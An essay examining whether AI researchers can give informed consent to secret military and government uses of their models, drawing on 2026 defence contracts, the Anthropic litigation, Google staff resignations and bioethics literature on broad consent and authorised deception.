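# Informed Consent of AI Researchers to Secret Government Uses of Their Work

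## What researchers are asked to accept, and what informed consent means

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, after learning and understanding what matters to the decision. Medicine and medical research have relied on it since the middle of the twentieth century. It now also applies to the researchers who build large AI models, because their employers supply those models to governments for secret work and most of the researchers will never find out how they were used.

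Usually, a researcher first improves a general-purpose model, meaning one that can attempt almost any task a user describes in words. Her company sells access to the public, then signs a contract with a defence department. She may learn of the contract from a newspaper. A copy of the model goes onto a network that she cannot access, and the company may see little of what happens there. Officers and analysts then use the model for their own work. This is a downstream use, which is any use that others later make of a model she contributed to. It is also a classified use, which the government keeps secret by law from anyone without a security clearance and a need to know.

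On 1 May 2026 the US defence department, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, announced agreements of this sort with eight companies. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". The models are to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making", which could describe anything from sorting supply orders to ranking targets.

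### How classification limits what anyone can know

The US government classifies secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure would do. To read information at a given level, a person needs both a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a need to know, meaning a task that requires that particular information. An air-gapped network is physically separated from the public internet, so a model on it cannot send usage logs or error reports back to its maker. The department ranks its cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 6 holds information up to Secret, and the May agreements cover both Level 6 and a higher Level 7, which the department did not define in its announcement. Google said in May 2025 that its air-gapped equipment was authorised for Level 6 and that customers could run Gemini, its main model, there and at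 the Top Secret tier, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

A researcher without a security clearance cannot see any secret uses of her work. Even with a clearance, she sees only what her own assignment requires, and she may not share it with the colleague at the next desk. A company can also hold a clearance, but this only lets it take on secret projects and does not clear its staff.

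How much the employer knows is less obvious, and the best evidence comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the department in March 2026 after a dispute over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts about Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. A monitor inside Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block or change anything the model does. Anthropic's usage policy forbade certain uses, but the court calls the policy "a purely contractual limit" because the company could not technically enforce it or directly see what the department did. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a filing to a second court in which the company said it also had no "kill switch".

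Anthropic had a motive for saying that it could neither see nor reach its model, because the government was accusing it of being able to tamper with the model remotely. But the government later abandoned that claim, so the point doesn't rest only on Anthropic's word. An employer without such access can tell its researchers very little about how their work is used, even if it wants to tell them everything.

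*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which OpenAI will run the model in the cloud, operate its own safety filters, and keep cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". If so, some people inside the company will know something about how the department uses the model, but they will not be allowed to repeat it. Checking for prohibited uses is also a narrower task than finding out what the model is used for.

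People outside the companies who might ask on a researcher's behalf have learned little. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary on 6 July that the department had told Congress nothing about the contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full text and an explanation of any differences between the companies' terms. A few uses have still become public. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Claude supported Project Maven, a military system, in selecting targets in the Iran conflict. A researcher can therefore sometimes learn the categories of use, but not which operations used the model, how often, or whether its output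 was correct.

### The contract terms of 2026

The central term in the 2026 contracts is a lawful-purpose clause, which lets a government use a model for any lawful purpose. It became department policy on 9 January 2026, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other US companies had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each, and at the time Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers still excluded some uses. When the department asked Anthropic to remove all the exclusions in autumn 2025, it dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It refused to drop those, and the talks collapsed in late February 2026. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February. Google signed in April, despite a protest letter from more than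 600 employees.

The evidence for the contract terms is uneven. OpenAI published extracts that it selected from its contract. Google's wording comes from press reports based on an unnamed source. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, there is little evidence beyond a remark in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that the company accepted the same "any lawful" terms as the others. Court findings describe Anthropic's terms, but that arrangement has ended.

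| | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic, to February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose | Uses within a policy that allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations |
| Exclusions | "Should not" serve domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Intentional domestic surveillance of US persons; directing weapons, or taking high-stakes decisions, where the rules require a human | No published terms | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare |
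| Control of safety filters | Google adjusts them at the government's request | OpenAI | No published terms | Anthropic trained the model; the monitor on it could not intervene |
| Right to monitor or veto | No veto over lawful operations | Cleared staff and OpenAI's own filters; OpenAI may end the contract after a breach | No published terms | No direct view of use and no technical veto |
| Where the terms come from | The Decoder, Transformer | OpenAI | Transformer | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |

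A clause that limits government use to lawful purposes excludes less than a newcomer might expect. Warren points out that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and that the department regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote on X that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting "can both be lawful under some circumstances". A clause that only requires a lawful purpose therefore does not by itself rule out either of these uses, which are the two that AI company staff have objected to most in public.

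Google's contract adds a weakly worded restriction that the system is not intended for, and should not be used for, the two disputed purposes without appropriate human oversight. Bullock reads "should not" as expressing a wish that the department could ignore without breaching the contract. Under the same contract, Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. OpenAI keeps control of its filters, while Google has reportedly promised to help the government change Google's.

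OpenAI's exclusions are firmer, though they depend on other rules. The contract bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a statute, regulation or department policy requires human control. Language that the company added on 2 March bars deliberate surveillance of US persons, including through personal data that the department buys commercially. The ban doesn't cover incidental surveillance, in which a search aimed at someone else collects Americans' data, and Warren has asked whether the eight agreements allow it. OpenAI says the contract ties use to the rules in force at signing, in answer to the worry that the government might change its policies. But the published passages give a date for only one policy, the department's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

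Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* concludes that the company's best argument rests on its control of the filters rather than on the contract's text. That seems right, judging by the published language. An OpenAI researcher who wants reassurance therefore has to trust her colleagues who have security clearances, since she cannot check their work and they cannot describe it to her.

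Secrecy law does not explain everything that researchers did not know. Transformer reports that Google staff learned the deal had been signed from news stories shared in group chats. An internal newsletter that day included a note from the company's president of global affairs supporting "lawful use of AI", with no mention of a contract. The agreement's existence was not secret, or not for long, since the government issued a press release about it four days later.

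### Anthropic's dispute in the courts

The government penalised Anthropic for its refusal, and by late 2026 the courts had not agreed on whether it could. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of defence contracts. Anthropic immediately said it would sue, and it brought two cases because the department had acted under two statutes.

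In the first, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and it saw no sign in the record that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The court also said the department remains free to choose any AI vendor.

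The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act as requiring no bad intent by the supplier, so it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the statute did require malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, notes that the majority attributed the designation to failed contract talks and saw no causal link to Anthropic's speech, which is hard to reconcile with the California court's findings.

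As part of its evidence in Washington, the government said that Anthropic had once asserted that a potential operation would breach its terms of use. This is hard to reconcile with a public statement in February by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company never objected to particular operations. If the government is right, someone at Anthropic knew about at least one planned use in advance, so a company can sometimes learn of a use by being asked about it, even when it has no technical means of monitoring the network.

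On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because of how the court had treated similar panel rulings since 2018. Researchers who work elsewhere also have a stake in the result, because written exclusions are among the few limits on classified use that people without a clearance can read, and a company takes a larger risk by insisting on them while the September ruling stands.

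### The elements of informed consent

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and authorisation. All five must be present. For example, consent given under threat is not valid, however much was disclosed.

Disclosure means telling a person what matters to their decision. Medical law has tried several standards for how much to disclose: what professionals customarily reveal, what a reasonable person in that position would want to know, and what this particular person would want to know. These standards give different results for an AI researcher. If Google's handling of its deal is typical, custom requires almost nothing. A reasonable researcher would presumably want to know whether her model helps to choose targets. A pacifist would want to know that any military contract exists, and might need no further detail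 to decide. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a coalition of worker groups at Google, Microsoft and Amazon asked for more than custom gives them, calling for transparency about contracts with other government agencies.

Understanding is a separate matter, because people can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate information. For example, an engineer who reads in Google's clause that the model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance could easily conclude that the contract bans it, but on Bullock's reading it does not.

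Consent is voluntary only if nobody coerces or manipulates the person into agreeing. People dispute whether ordinary economic pressure, such as a mortgage or a visa tied to the job, undermines voluntariness. Deception undermines it more clearly. One unnamed DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands, and had urged staff to trust them. If this single anonymous account is accurate, anyone who stayed because of those assurances relied on a claim that turned out to be false.

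Competence, the mental capacity to make the decision in question, raises no difficulty for professional researchers.

Consent is an act of authorisation, in which one person permits another to do something. Knowing about something or putting up with it is not the same as permitting it, so a researcher who reads about a defence contract and goes back to work has not necessarily authorised anything. A signature doesn't always settle the question, because an institution's rules can treat a form as valid even if the person who signed it understood little of it. Lawyers may care mainly about the form, but anyone asking whether the researcher shares responsibility for what follows will care about what she understood and meant when she signed.

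### Specific, broad and blanket consent

The familiar types of consent differ mainly in scope, the set of uses they permit. The clearest definitions come from research on stored medical data, where scientists want to reuse records for studies that nobody had planned when the patient signed. In *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, Van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) define three types. Specific consent, which they simply call informed consent, covers a research purpose that the patient learns in advance. Broad consent covers future research described only in general terms, typically with limits, such as a bar on commercial use or genetic studies, and with safeguards, such as review by an ethics committee or a right to withdraw. Blanket consent permits any future use.

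Broad and blanket consent can look alike to the person signing, since in both cases she doesn't know what the next project will be. Unlike blanket consent, broad consent has someone keep checking new projects against its limits, and it lets her withdraw later. Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues found that these conditions mattered a great deal to the people they interviewed, 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations. Most of those who spoke well of reusing data were endorsing reuse under some set of rules, and many wanted to be told what a project was for. The sample is small, and the members all belonged to organisations that run their own data registries, so the findings are weak evidence about patients in general.

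The scope of consent can also widen over time. In Europe, broad consent to the use of medical data can last up to 30 years, long enough for the law and accepted research practice to change. AI policy changes faster. In 2018 Google pledged never to use its AI for weapons or surveillance, and in 2025 it dropped the pledge. A researcher who joined in between could have seen the scope of acceptable uses change within a couple of years without signing anything new.

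By these definitions, Google's reported terms come close to blanket permission, because the law is the only firm limit and Google has no veto. OpenAI's resemble broad permission, with stated exclusions and some continuing oversight by cleared staff. Anthropic's earlier terms had clear exclusions but almost no way to check that they were followed. In each case, the company gives the government permission. What a researcher permits, if anything, depends on her dealings with her employer. A company can grant the government every lawful use even if its staff have agreed to far less or have never been asked.

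### From the people studied to the people who do the research

In research ethics, informed consent is meant to protect the people scientists study, who bear the risk and so should decide whether to take part. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, begins by requiring the voluntary consent of the human subject.

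An AI researcher conducts the research, and nobody experiments on her or reads her medical file. Her stake is her part in what her work is later used to do. The people a classified use might injure are strangers to her, and nobody asks their permission. Applying the language of informed consent to her therefore extends it beyond its usual meaning, which requires an argument.

The nearest comparison is the patient who gives data to a registry. Like the researcher, she hands something over once, and others later use it for purposes she cannot see. Some of the studies that van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues review found people less willing to share when pharmaceutical companies would get access, which suggests that donors care whose purposes they serve, and not only whether the data might be used against them. If that concern deserves respect in a donor, it is not obvious why it should be ignored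 in an engineer. The comparison is imperfect because the donor gives away information about herself and receives nothing for it, while the researcher sells her labour and the company owns what she makes. Some doubt that the idea of consent applies to the researcher at all, since an owner does not ordinarily need permission to sell its own product.

### A hypothetical researcher

An invented case makes the disagreements easier to compare. A researcher joins an AI company in 2023. The company sells a chatbot and access to its models. It has no classified customers, and nobody mentions any when it hires her. Her employment contract assigns everything she produces to the company. She works on instruction following. She gathers long, awkward requests, pairs them with good answers, and trains the model on them until it stops missing conditions in the requests. The method works, and the company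 uses it in later models. In the spring of 2026, she reads in the news that the company has sold its model for classified work under a lawful-purpose clause. The company publicly names a few things the model should not do. She has no clearance, and she never learns more through a leak or scandal. She can resign, but the company would keep her method and the trained model would remain on the classified network.

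Her case is harder than that of someone who had worked on, say, drone navigation, because her speciality, instruction following, helps with everything. Her work gives a better answer to an analyst who wants a list of late shipments that meet five conditions, and also to one who wants a list of people who meet five conditions. She cannot confine her contribution to harmless uses or honestly claim that it played no part in the others.

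Her position also changes between 2023 and 2026. When she took the job, the classified work was an unforeseen use, so nobody could have told her about it. Once the model is running on the closed network, that work is a withheld use, because someone knows what the model is doing and keeps it from her. Any consent she gave by accepting the job came before anyone knew of this use, but if she consents now by staying, other people know what she is agreeing to and she does not.

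## The view that accepting the job is consent enough

On one view, the hypothetical researcher consented when she took the job, so she has nothing left to decide. Most paid work already operates this way, and the case for the view has four steps.

1. She is a competent adult whose skills are in demand. She sells her labour, and the right to whatever it produces, for a salary and usually some shares. Her contract says so plainly.
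2. She knows what kind of thing she is making. A general-purpose model is valuable because many customers can use it for many jobs, so anyone who improves one knows that strangers will put it to uses she never hears about.
3. She may leave at any time, so each month that she stays renews the agreement.
4. Somebody has to choose among the lawful uses, and she has left that choice to others. Her employer picks the customers, and an elected government decides what its armed forces do. If she thinks the law permits too much, she can vote and campaign like anyone else.

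If all four steps hold, the researcher has consented to whatever her employer may lawfully do with what she made. A steelworker is in much the same position, since his steel may go into a bridge or a tank without anyone asking him. The view also avoids requiring every one of the thousands of people who contribute to a large model to approve each use, which would let one person block a use that everyone else supported.

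The second step is the weak one, because knowing that a product has many buyers falls well short of the disclosure that informed consent usually requires. A defender of this view has to explain how a researcher can consent to a use of her work that nobody has told her about.

### Agreeing not to be told

The best explanation is agreed non-disclosure, in which a person knowingly agrees that others will keep certain facts from her. For example, a woman may join a genetic study and ask never to hear her own results, and not knowing them doesn't make her participation any less her own choice.

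Research ethics has a more developed version of this idea, because some experiments only work if the participants don't know what the experimenters are doing. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, proposed telling people before they enrol that a study involves deception, but not what the deception is. He called this "second order consent".

Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, applied the idea to studies of the improvement that people can feel after a treatment with no active ingredient. In one design, experimenters give some participants a drug and others a placebo, then tell part of each group the truth about what they received and the rest the opposite. Comparing the four groups separates the drug's effect from the effect of people's expectations, but it requires lying to two of them. Miller and colleagues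 would keep the lie but warn participants about it in advance, which they call authorised deception. Their model consent form states that the investigators have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent ethics committee has found the account of the major risks and benefits accurate, and that participants will receive an explanation at the end.

Such warnings don't seem to drive people away or distort their behaviour, though the evidence is thin. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which 68 psychology students read transcripts from a rape trial and judged who was responsible for the rape. Half had received a consent form saying that the experimenters might purposely misinform them, and their judgements did not differ from the other half's. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that psychology students may expect some deception anyway. In a clinical study, researchers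 told patients that they were withholding details of its purpose, and found no substantial effect on enrolment.

An AI company could keep classified uses of its models secret from its researchers without lying to them. William & Mary's guidance for researchers, *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, distinguishes deception, which leads people to believe something false, from incomplete disclosure, which leaves something out. Secrecy about classified uses requires only incomplete disclosure. University of Nevada, Reno's *342. Informed Consent and Incomplete Disclosure or Deception* recommends that consent materials, where feasible, tell participants that the investigators are withholding some information and will explain it later. A company could similarly state in its offer letters that governments may use its models for secret purposes and that it will not be able to tell researchers what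 those purposes are. A researcher who understood that statement and signed would have agreed not to be told, so it would be odd to say that she had not consented merely because some facts were missing.

But authorised deception comes with conditions, and the published terms of the 2026 contracts meet none of them. No independent committee assures a company's staff that the secret uses involve nothing seriously objectionable, and nobody promises them an explanation afterwards. US rules automatically declassify many government records after 25 years, with broad exceptions, so a researcher might learn something decades later.

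*Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Um 2024) quotes an earlier paper in which Wendler and Miller say that experimenters should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. This condition is harder still to meet, because whether a model helps to choose targets would affect the willingness of at least some AI researchers, and secrecy hides that kind of fact.

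Um thinks that even authorised deception gives people too little detail about what they are agreeing to, because they consent to deception only "in the abstract". He suggests naming the domain in which it may occur. Poker players, for example, agree that opponents may mislead them about the cards in their hands, but not that opponents may hide an extra card up their sleeves. He also suggests listing the possibilities without saying which is real. An experimenter can tell a participant that a pill may be either medicine or sugar, and if she is willing to take either, she doesn't need to know which one she is given.

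The same method would work at an AI company. A manager could say that the model may help with supply planning, intelligence analysis or selecting targets, and ask whether the researcher would still work on it. If she would accept all three, her consent covers whichever use is real. The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't give her such a list, because she would have to know the law on surveillance and weapons to work out which uses it covers.

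An ethics committee can't fully make up for a missing list, because it doesn't know what each person would object to. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises this problem for patients, whose ethical and religious concerns differ and may only come out when someone discusses the details with them. Among AI researchers, a pacifist might object to the supply planning, while a colleague might accept everything except domestic surveillance.

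Researchers can agree not to be told about every use of their work. Such an agreement supports the view that accepting the job is consent enough, but only for researchers who were warned and had some idea of what the warning covered. It gives little support when the employer never mentioned secret customers, because a researcher who only guessed that she would not hear about every use has not agreed to that.

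### Soldiers and cleared staff

Defenders of this view can also point to people who accept unknown tasks for a living. A volunteer soldier enlists without knowing which war he will fight in, and his officers need not explain the purpose of an order. An engineer with a security clearance may spend years on one component without learning what the whole machine does. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on material for the atomic bomb, and most learned what their work was for only when the news of Hiroshima broke.

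These cases show that a person can consent to a role without knowing each task in advance, and can accept secrecy as one of its terms. The AI researcher is freer than the soldier in one respect, because she can resign without committing an offence.

The comparison is weaker on what people know when they join. A recruit knows that armies kill people. The workers at Oak Ridge knew they had joined a secret war project, even if they knew nothing else about it, and anyone applying for a clearance can tell from the background investigation what kind of job it is. Someone who joined an AI company in 2023 to improve a chatbot had no such warning. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former Google employee who resigned over an earlier military contract says that AI staff had not necessarily expected to work for a defence contractor.

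Soldiers also keep a limited power of refusal. A soldier may refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and the law can punish him for obeying it. He can refuse because he receives the order and can see what it requires. An AI researcher receives no such order. Her manager asks her to make the model follow long instructions more reliably, which is harmless in itself, and an officer she will never meet decides how to use the model. An employee with a security clearance is somewhere in between. Unlike her uncleared colleagues, she sees part of the secret work, so she can report suspected crimes to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency.

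The comparison with soldiers is stronger for people who took jobs working on the models at one of the defence department's eight suppliers after it named them in May 2026, because they can know that they are joining a military supplier. They still have no equivalent of the soldier's chance to refuse.

### Is the choice voluntary?

An employer who says "accept these terms or work elsewhere" usually isn't making a threat, though it can sound like one. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (Steel and Wendler, 2022) explains why, although it is about patients in clinical trials. It uses the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test, on which one person coerces another by threatening to take away something she has a right to unless she does what he wants. A robber with a gun does this, but a surgeon whose patient will die without an operation does not, because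 the surgeon isn't threatening to take away anything the patient is entitled to. The patient's consent is valid even though she has no acceptable alternative.

They illustrate the test with two dinners. In the first, a poor man qualifies for a publicly funded meal, but a charity worker refuses to give it to him unless he brings a bottle of wine. This is coercion, because he already has a right to the meal. In the second, a host offers to cook for an acquaintance, but only if the acquaintance brings wine. Both people must bring wine or go without the dinner, but the acquaintance has no right to eat at the host's house, so the host isn't coercing anyone.

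Nobody has a right to a job at an AI company either. An applicant who is told that she must accept secret government customers is in the same position as the acquaintance, and she can decline. Steel and Wendler rule out some conditions, such as requiring participants to wash the investigators' cars at weekends, because car washing serves none of the purposes that justify a trial. But selling software to a large customer does serve the purposes of a software company.

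Steel and Wendler also defend a condition much like the one AI researchers face. Some trials require patients to let scientists keep their leftover blood or tissue for unspecified future research. The US office that oversees research on human subjects has called this coercive when the trial might benefit the patient. Steel and Wendler disagree, even though 4 to 40 per cent of people in the surveys they cite would refuse such storage. If investigators may set that condition for someone with cancer, it is hard to see how an AI company coerces a well-paid engineer by setting a similar one.

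Their defence depends partly on protections that an engineer lacks. They judge conditions against a list of ethical requirements for clinical research that includes independent review and social value. A company has no duty to show an outside committee that its contracts do good. The argument also supports only one of the elements of consent, because an engineer who wasn't coerced may still not have been informed.

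Leaving can also be hard, which matters for the claim that she renews her agreement every month. Technology companies commonly pay part of a salary in shares that become the employee's property over about four years, and anyone who resigns early loses the rest. A foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled staff, has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country.

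Moving to a competitor may not solve the problem, since most of the large ones have accepted similar terms. Layoffs across the industry have also weakened the position of technology workers, according to Nolan. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes research scientist Alex Turner's departure over the company's contract. He did not contact competing labs, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and was unemployed when he published the essay in July.

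On Wertheimer's test none of this is coercion. An employer doesn't violate anyone's rights by paying in shares, and it didn't write the visa rules. But how much a researcher would lose by leaving affects what her decision to stay can show. A senior researcher who could move to any lab tomorrow but stays is probably content enough with the terms. A junior colleague with a visa and two years of unvested shares might stay even if she objected strongly. She also had less to lose on the day she joined, before she had shares or a family settled nearby, so the view is more plausible about the original choice than about the monthly renewals.

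### Google's changed terms

Staff who joined Google between 2018 and early 2025 can say that they took the job on different terms. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles. As Turner recounts, a section headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the same year DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as did its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Jeff Dean, a senior Google AI researcher who later became the company's chief scientist.

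Google announced new principles without the two prohibitions on 4 February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that the post gave global competition for AI leadership as the reason. The current principles refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*.

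A defender of the view could argue from these dates that an attentive employee could see where the company was heading. Google dropped the prohibitions publicly, more than a year before it signed the classified contract in April 2026. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform that offered Gemini to all its personnel, and in March 2026 Google supplied it with AI agents for unclassified work, as IBTimes UK also reports. A statement of corporate principles is also not ordinarily part of an employment contract, and companies revise such statements.

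This is not a good reply, because Google's managers reassured workers in the meantime. Turner writes that throughout March 2026 senior managers told him not to worry, because the leadership cared about the same issues and would not sign a deal for "all lawful use". He thought they were wrong and circulated a memo explaining why Google was likely to give in. His account fits what an unnamed DeepMind researcher told Transformer, though the two accounts may not be independent. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, said in the spring that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership. Biddle (2026) later reported her resignation in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

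In its public replies, Google has neither confirmed nor denied what managers told staff in March. It told Business Insider that the agreement was an amendment to an existing contract. In October a spokesperson told the BBC that Google reviews public-sector contracts for compliance with its use policies and AI principles, has dedicated channels for employees' concerns, and has strict policies against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. There is some evidence that the review process affects Google's decisions, since Turner, who has no reason to flatter the company, credits it with Google's decision to stop bidding for a drone contract.

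Much depends on what the managers meant. If they were giving an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong, staff who relied on it were unlucky but not deceived. If they were speaking for the company, or knew that talks were under way, then employees who stayed in March because of the assurances relied on false information from their employer, and their staying was not informed consent. Turner is not an example of this because he never believed the assurances, and the employees who did believe them have the strongest complaint.

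An assurance can also change the result of Wertheimer's test. The acquaintance had no right to dinner, but if the host had promised him one without conditions and then demanded wine at the door, he could reasonably say she was withholding something she owed him. An employee has a similar complaint if her company promised not to make such a deal, then made it and left her to accept it or resign. The complaint may have no legal force, but morally she is closer to the poor man at the charity than to a new applicant who hears the terms before accepting.

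Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that researchers who left in 2026 said the deals went beyond what they had expected when they joined. That expectation was reasonable for anyone hired under the 2018 principles, but less so for someone who joined after February 2025.

### What silence can show

More than 600 employees signed the April letter against classified work. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employs more than 180,000 people, so a defender of this view could say that nearly everyone else accepted the change by continuing to work as before.

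Silence can amount to agreement. If a tennis club writes to its members that fees will rise in June unless they object by May, a member who reads the letter and does nothing has agreed to pay. Her silence counts as agreement because she knew about the change, knew how the club would interpret her silence, and could easily have objected.

At Google, by contrast, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff still didn't know about the deal a week after it was signed, and that some hadn't heard of the letter either. Google didn't announce the agreement to its staff, so it could hardly have told them that continuing to work would count as approval.

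They also had reasons to keep quiet. A former employee told Nolan that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and an internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Transformer recalls that Google fired more than two dozen people after protests in 2024 over an Israeli government contract. In IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Liguori says that colleagues fear retaliation and damage to their careers. Google denies that staff lack a safe way to raise concerns. Whoever is right, an employee who believes she will suffer for objecting may keep quiet without agreeing. Liguori also spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract, and others under similar restrictions may have views that outsiders never hear.

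Many employees spoke out. In late February, Turner took a day or two to gather about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff on a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind later voted on a bid for union recognition, which they hoped to use to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. The union said that 98 per cent were in favour, according to Fortune (2026). Union members were probably more likely than their colleagues to object, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion across DeepMind. But it shows that some people can stay in a job while openly refusing to approve what their employer does.

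The majority's silence also doesn't show that they secretly objected. Some of them probably think that helping the armed forces of a democracy is a good use of their work, and the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. An outsider can infer only that someone who stayed preferred to stay, given what she knew and what she would lose by leaving.

### The hypothetical researcher's case

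On this view, the researcher has consented because she assigned her work to the company knowing it would help every kind of user. She could have resigned when she read about the classified contract in 2026, and if she stays, she accepts it. She doesn't know what the analysts on the closed network are doing, but she has never known what most of the company's customers do.

This view is partly right, because nobody coerced her and her contract lets the company sell a model containing her method without asking her. But the contract only covers who owns the method and who chooses the customers. When she signed in 2023, nobody told her that some customers would be secret or that she would never learn what they did, so she did not agree to that.

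The view is more plausible for the work she does after reading the news. She now knows that the contract exists, what the company has said the model should not do, and that she will probably never learn more. If she thinks this over and tells her manager that she is willing to continue on those terms, she has given something close to blanket consent for her future work, but not if she says nothing and stays because her visa depends on the job. The view best fits a colleague who joins a few months later, after receiving an offer letter that mentions secret government customers, and who had another job offer.

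## The view that general consent is valid within limits and under oversight

A new employee learns very little about what she is agreeing to from an offer letter that only mentions secret government customers. On a second view, the company could tell her much more without disclosing any particular operation. It would tell her which kinds of use to expect, which ones it rules out, and who checks that customers keep to those limits. Her consent would then be broad rather than blanket, because it would cover only uses within the limits she was told about.

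The idea comes from biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for research that nobody has planned yet. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) discusses UK Biobank among other projects. UK Biobank set out to recruit 500,000 people aged 40 to 69, and it collects data about them for as long as they take part. When a woman gives blood at 45, nobody can tell her about a study that a scientist will first think of when she is 60. The biobank could write to her before each new study, but donors move house, lose interest or die. Defenders of broad consent say that she can instead consent once, in general terms, to future research.

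A researcher who improves a general-purpose AI model is in much the same position.

### Whether consent has to be specific

Mats Hansson, a bioethicist at Uppsala University, has defended broad consent for two decades. In *Ethics and biobanks* (2008), he answers two critics, the Canadian health lawyer Timothy Caulfield and the Icelandic philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason, who hold that consent without specific information is not valid. Árnason argues that people can give informed consent only to a particular study whose aims and methods they know. "The more general the consent is, the less informed it becomes," he writes. He considers it misleading to speak of informed consent to research that nobody has yet foreseen.

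Hansson replies that this begs the question, because the critics assume that only specific information can be appropriate. He and his colleagues think a person has enough information when she knows everything relevant to her choice. Suppose 20 future studies will use the same stored blood, with the same small risk to privacy and the same sort of medical benefit. A donor who knows about the risk and the benefit already knows what matters to her about all 20. She may later learn that one of them concerned kidney disease, but knowing this beforehand would not have changed her answer.

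This is a good reply for that donor, but only if the studies are alike in the ways she cares about. A donor who doesn't mind whether scientists study kidneys or hearts may still refuse to help with research on embryonic stem cells, and in her case Caulfield and Árnason are right. The uses of a general-purpose model differ far more than most biobank studies do. Using a model to list late shipments doesn't carry the same risks or benefits as using it to list people to kill, so a description general enough to cover both leaves out what most researchers would want to know. Hansson's argument could still apply to a narrower group of uses, such as those involving supplies and maintenance.

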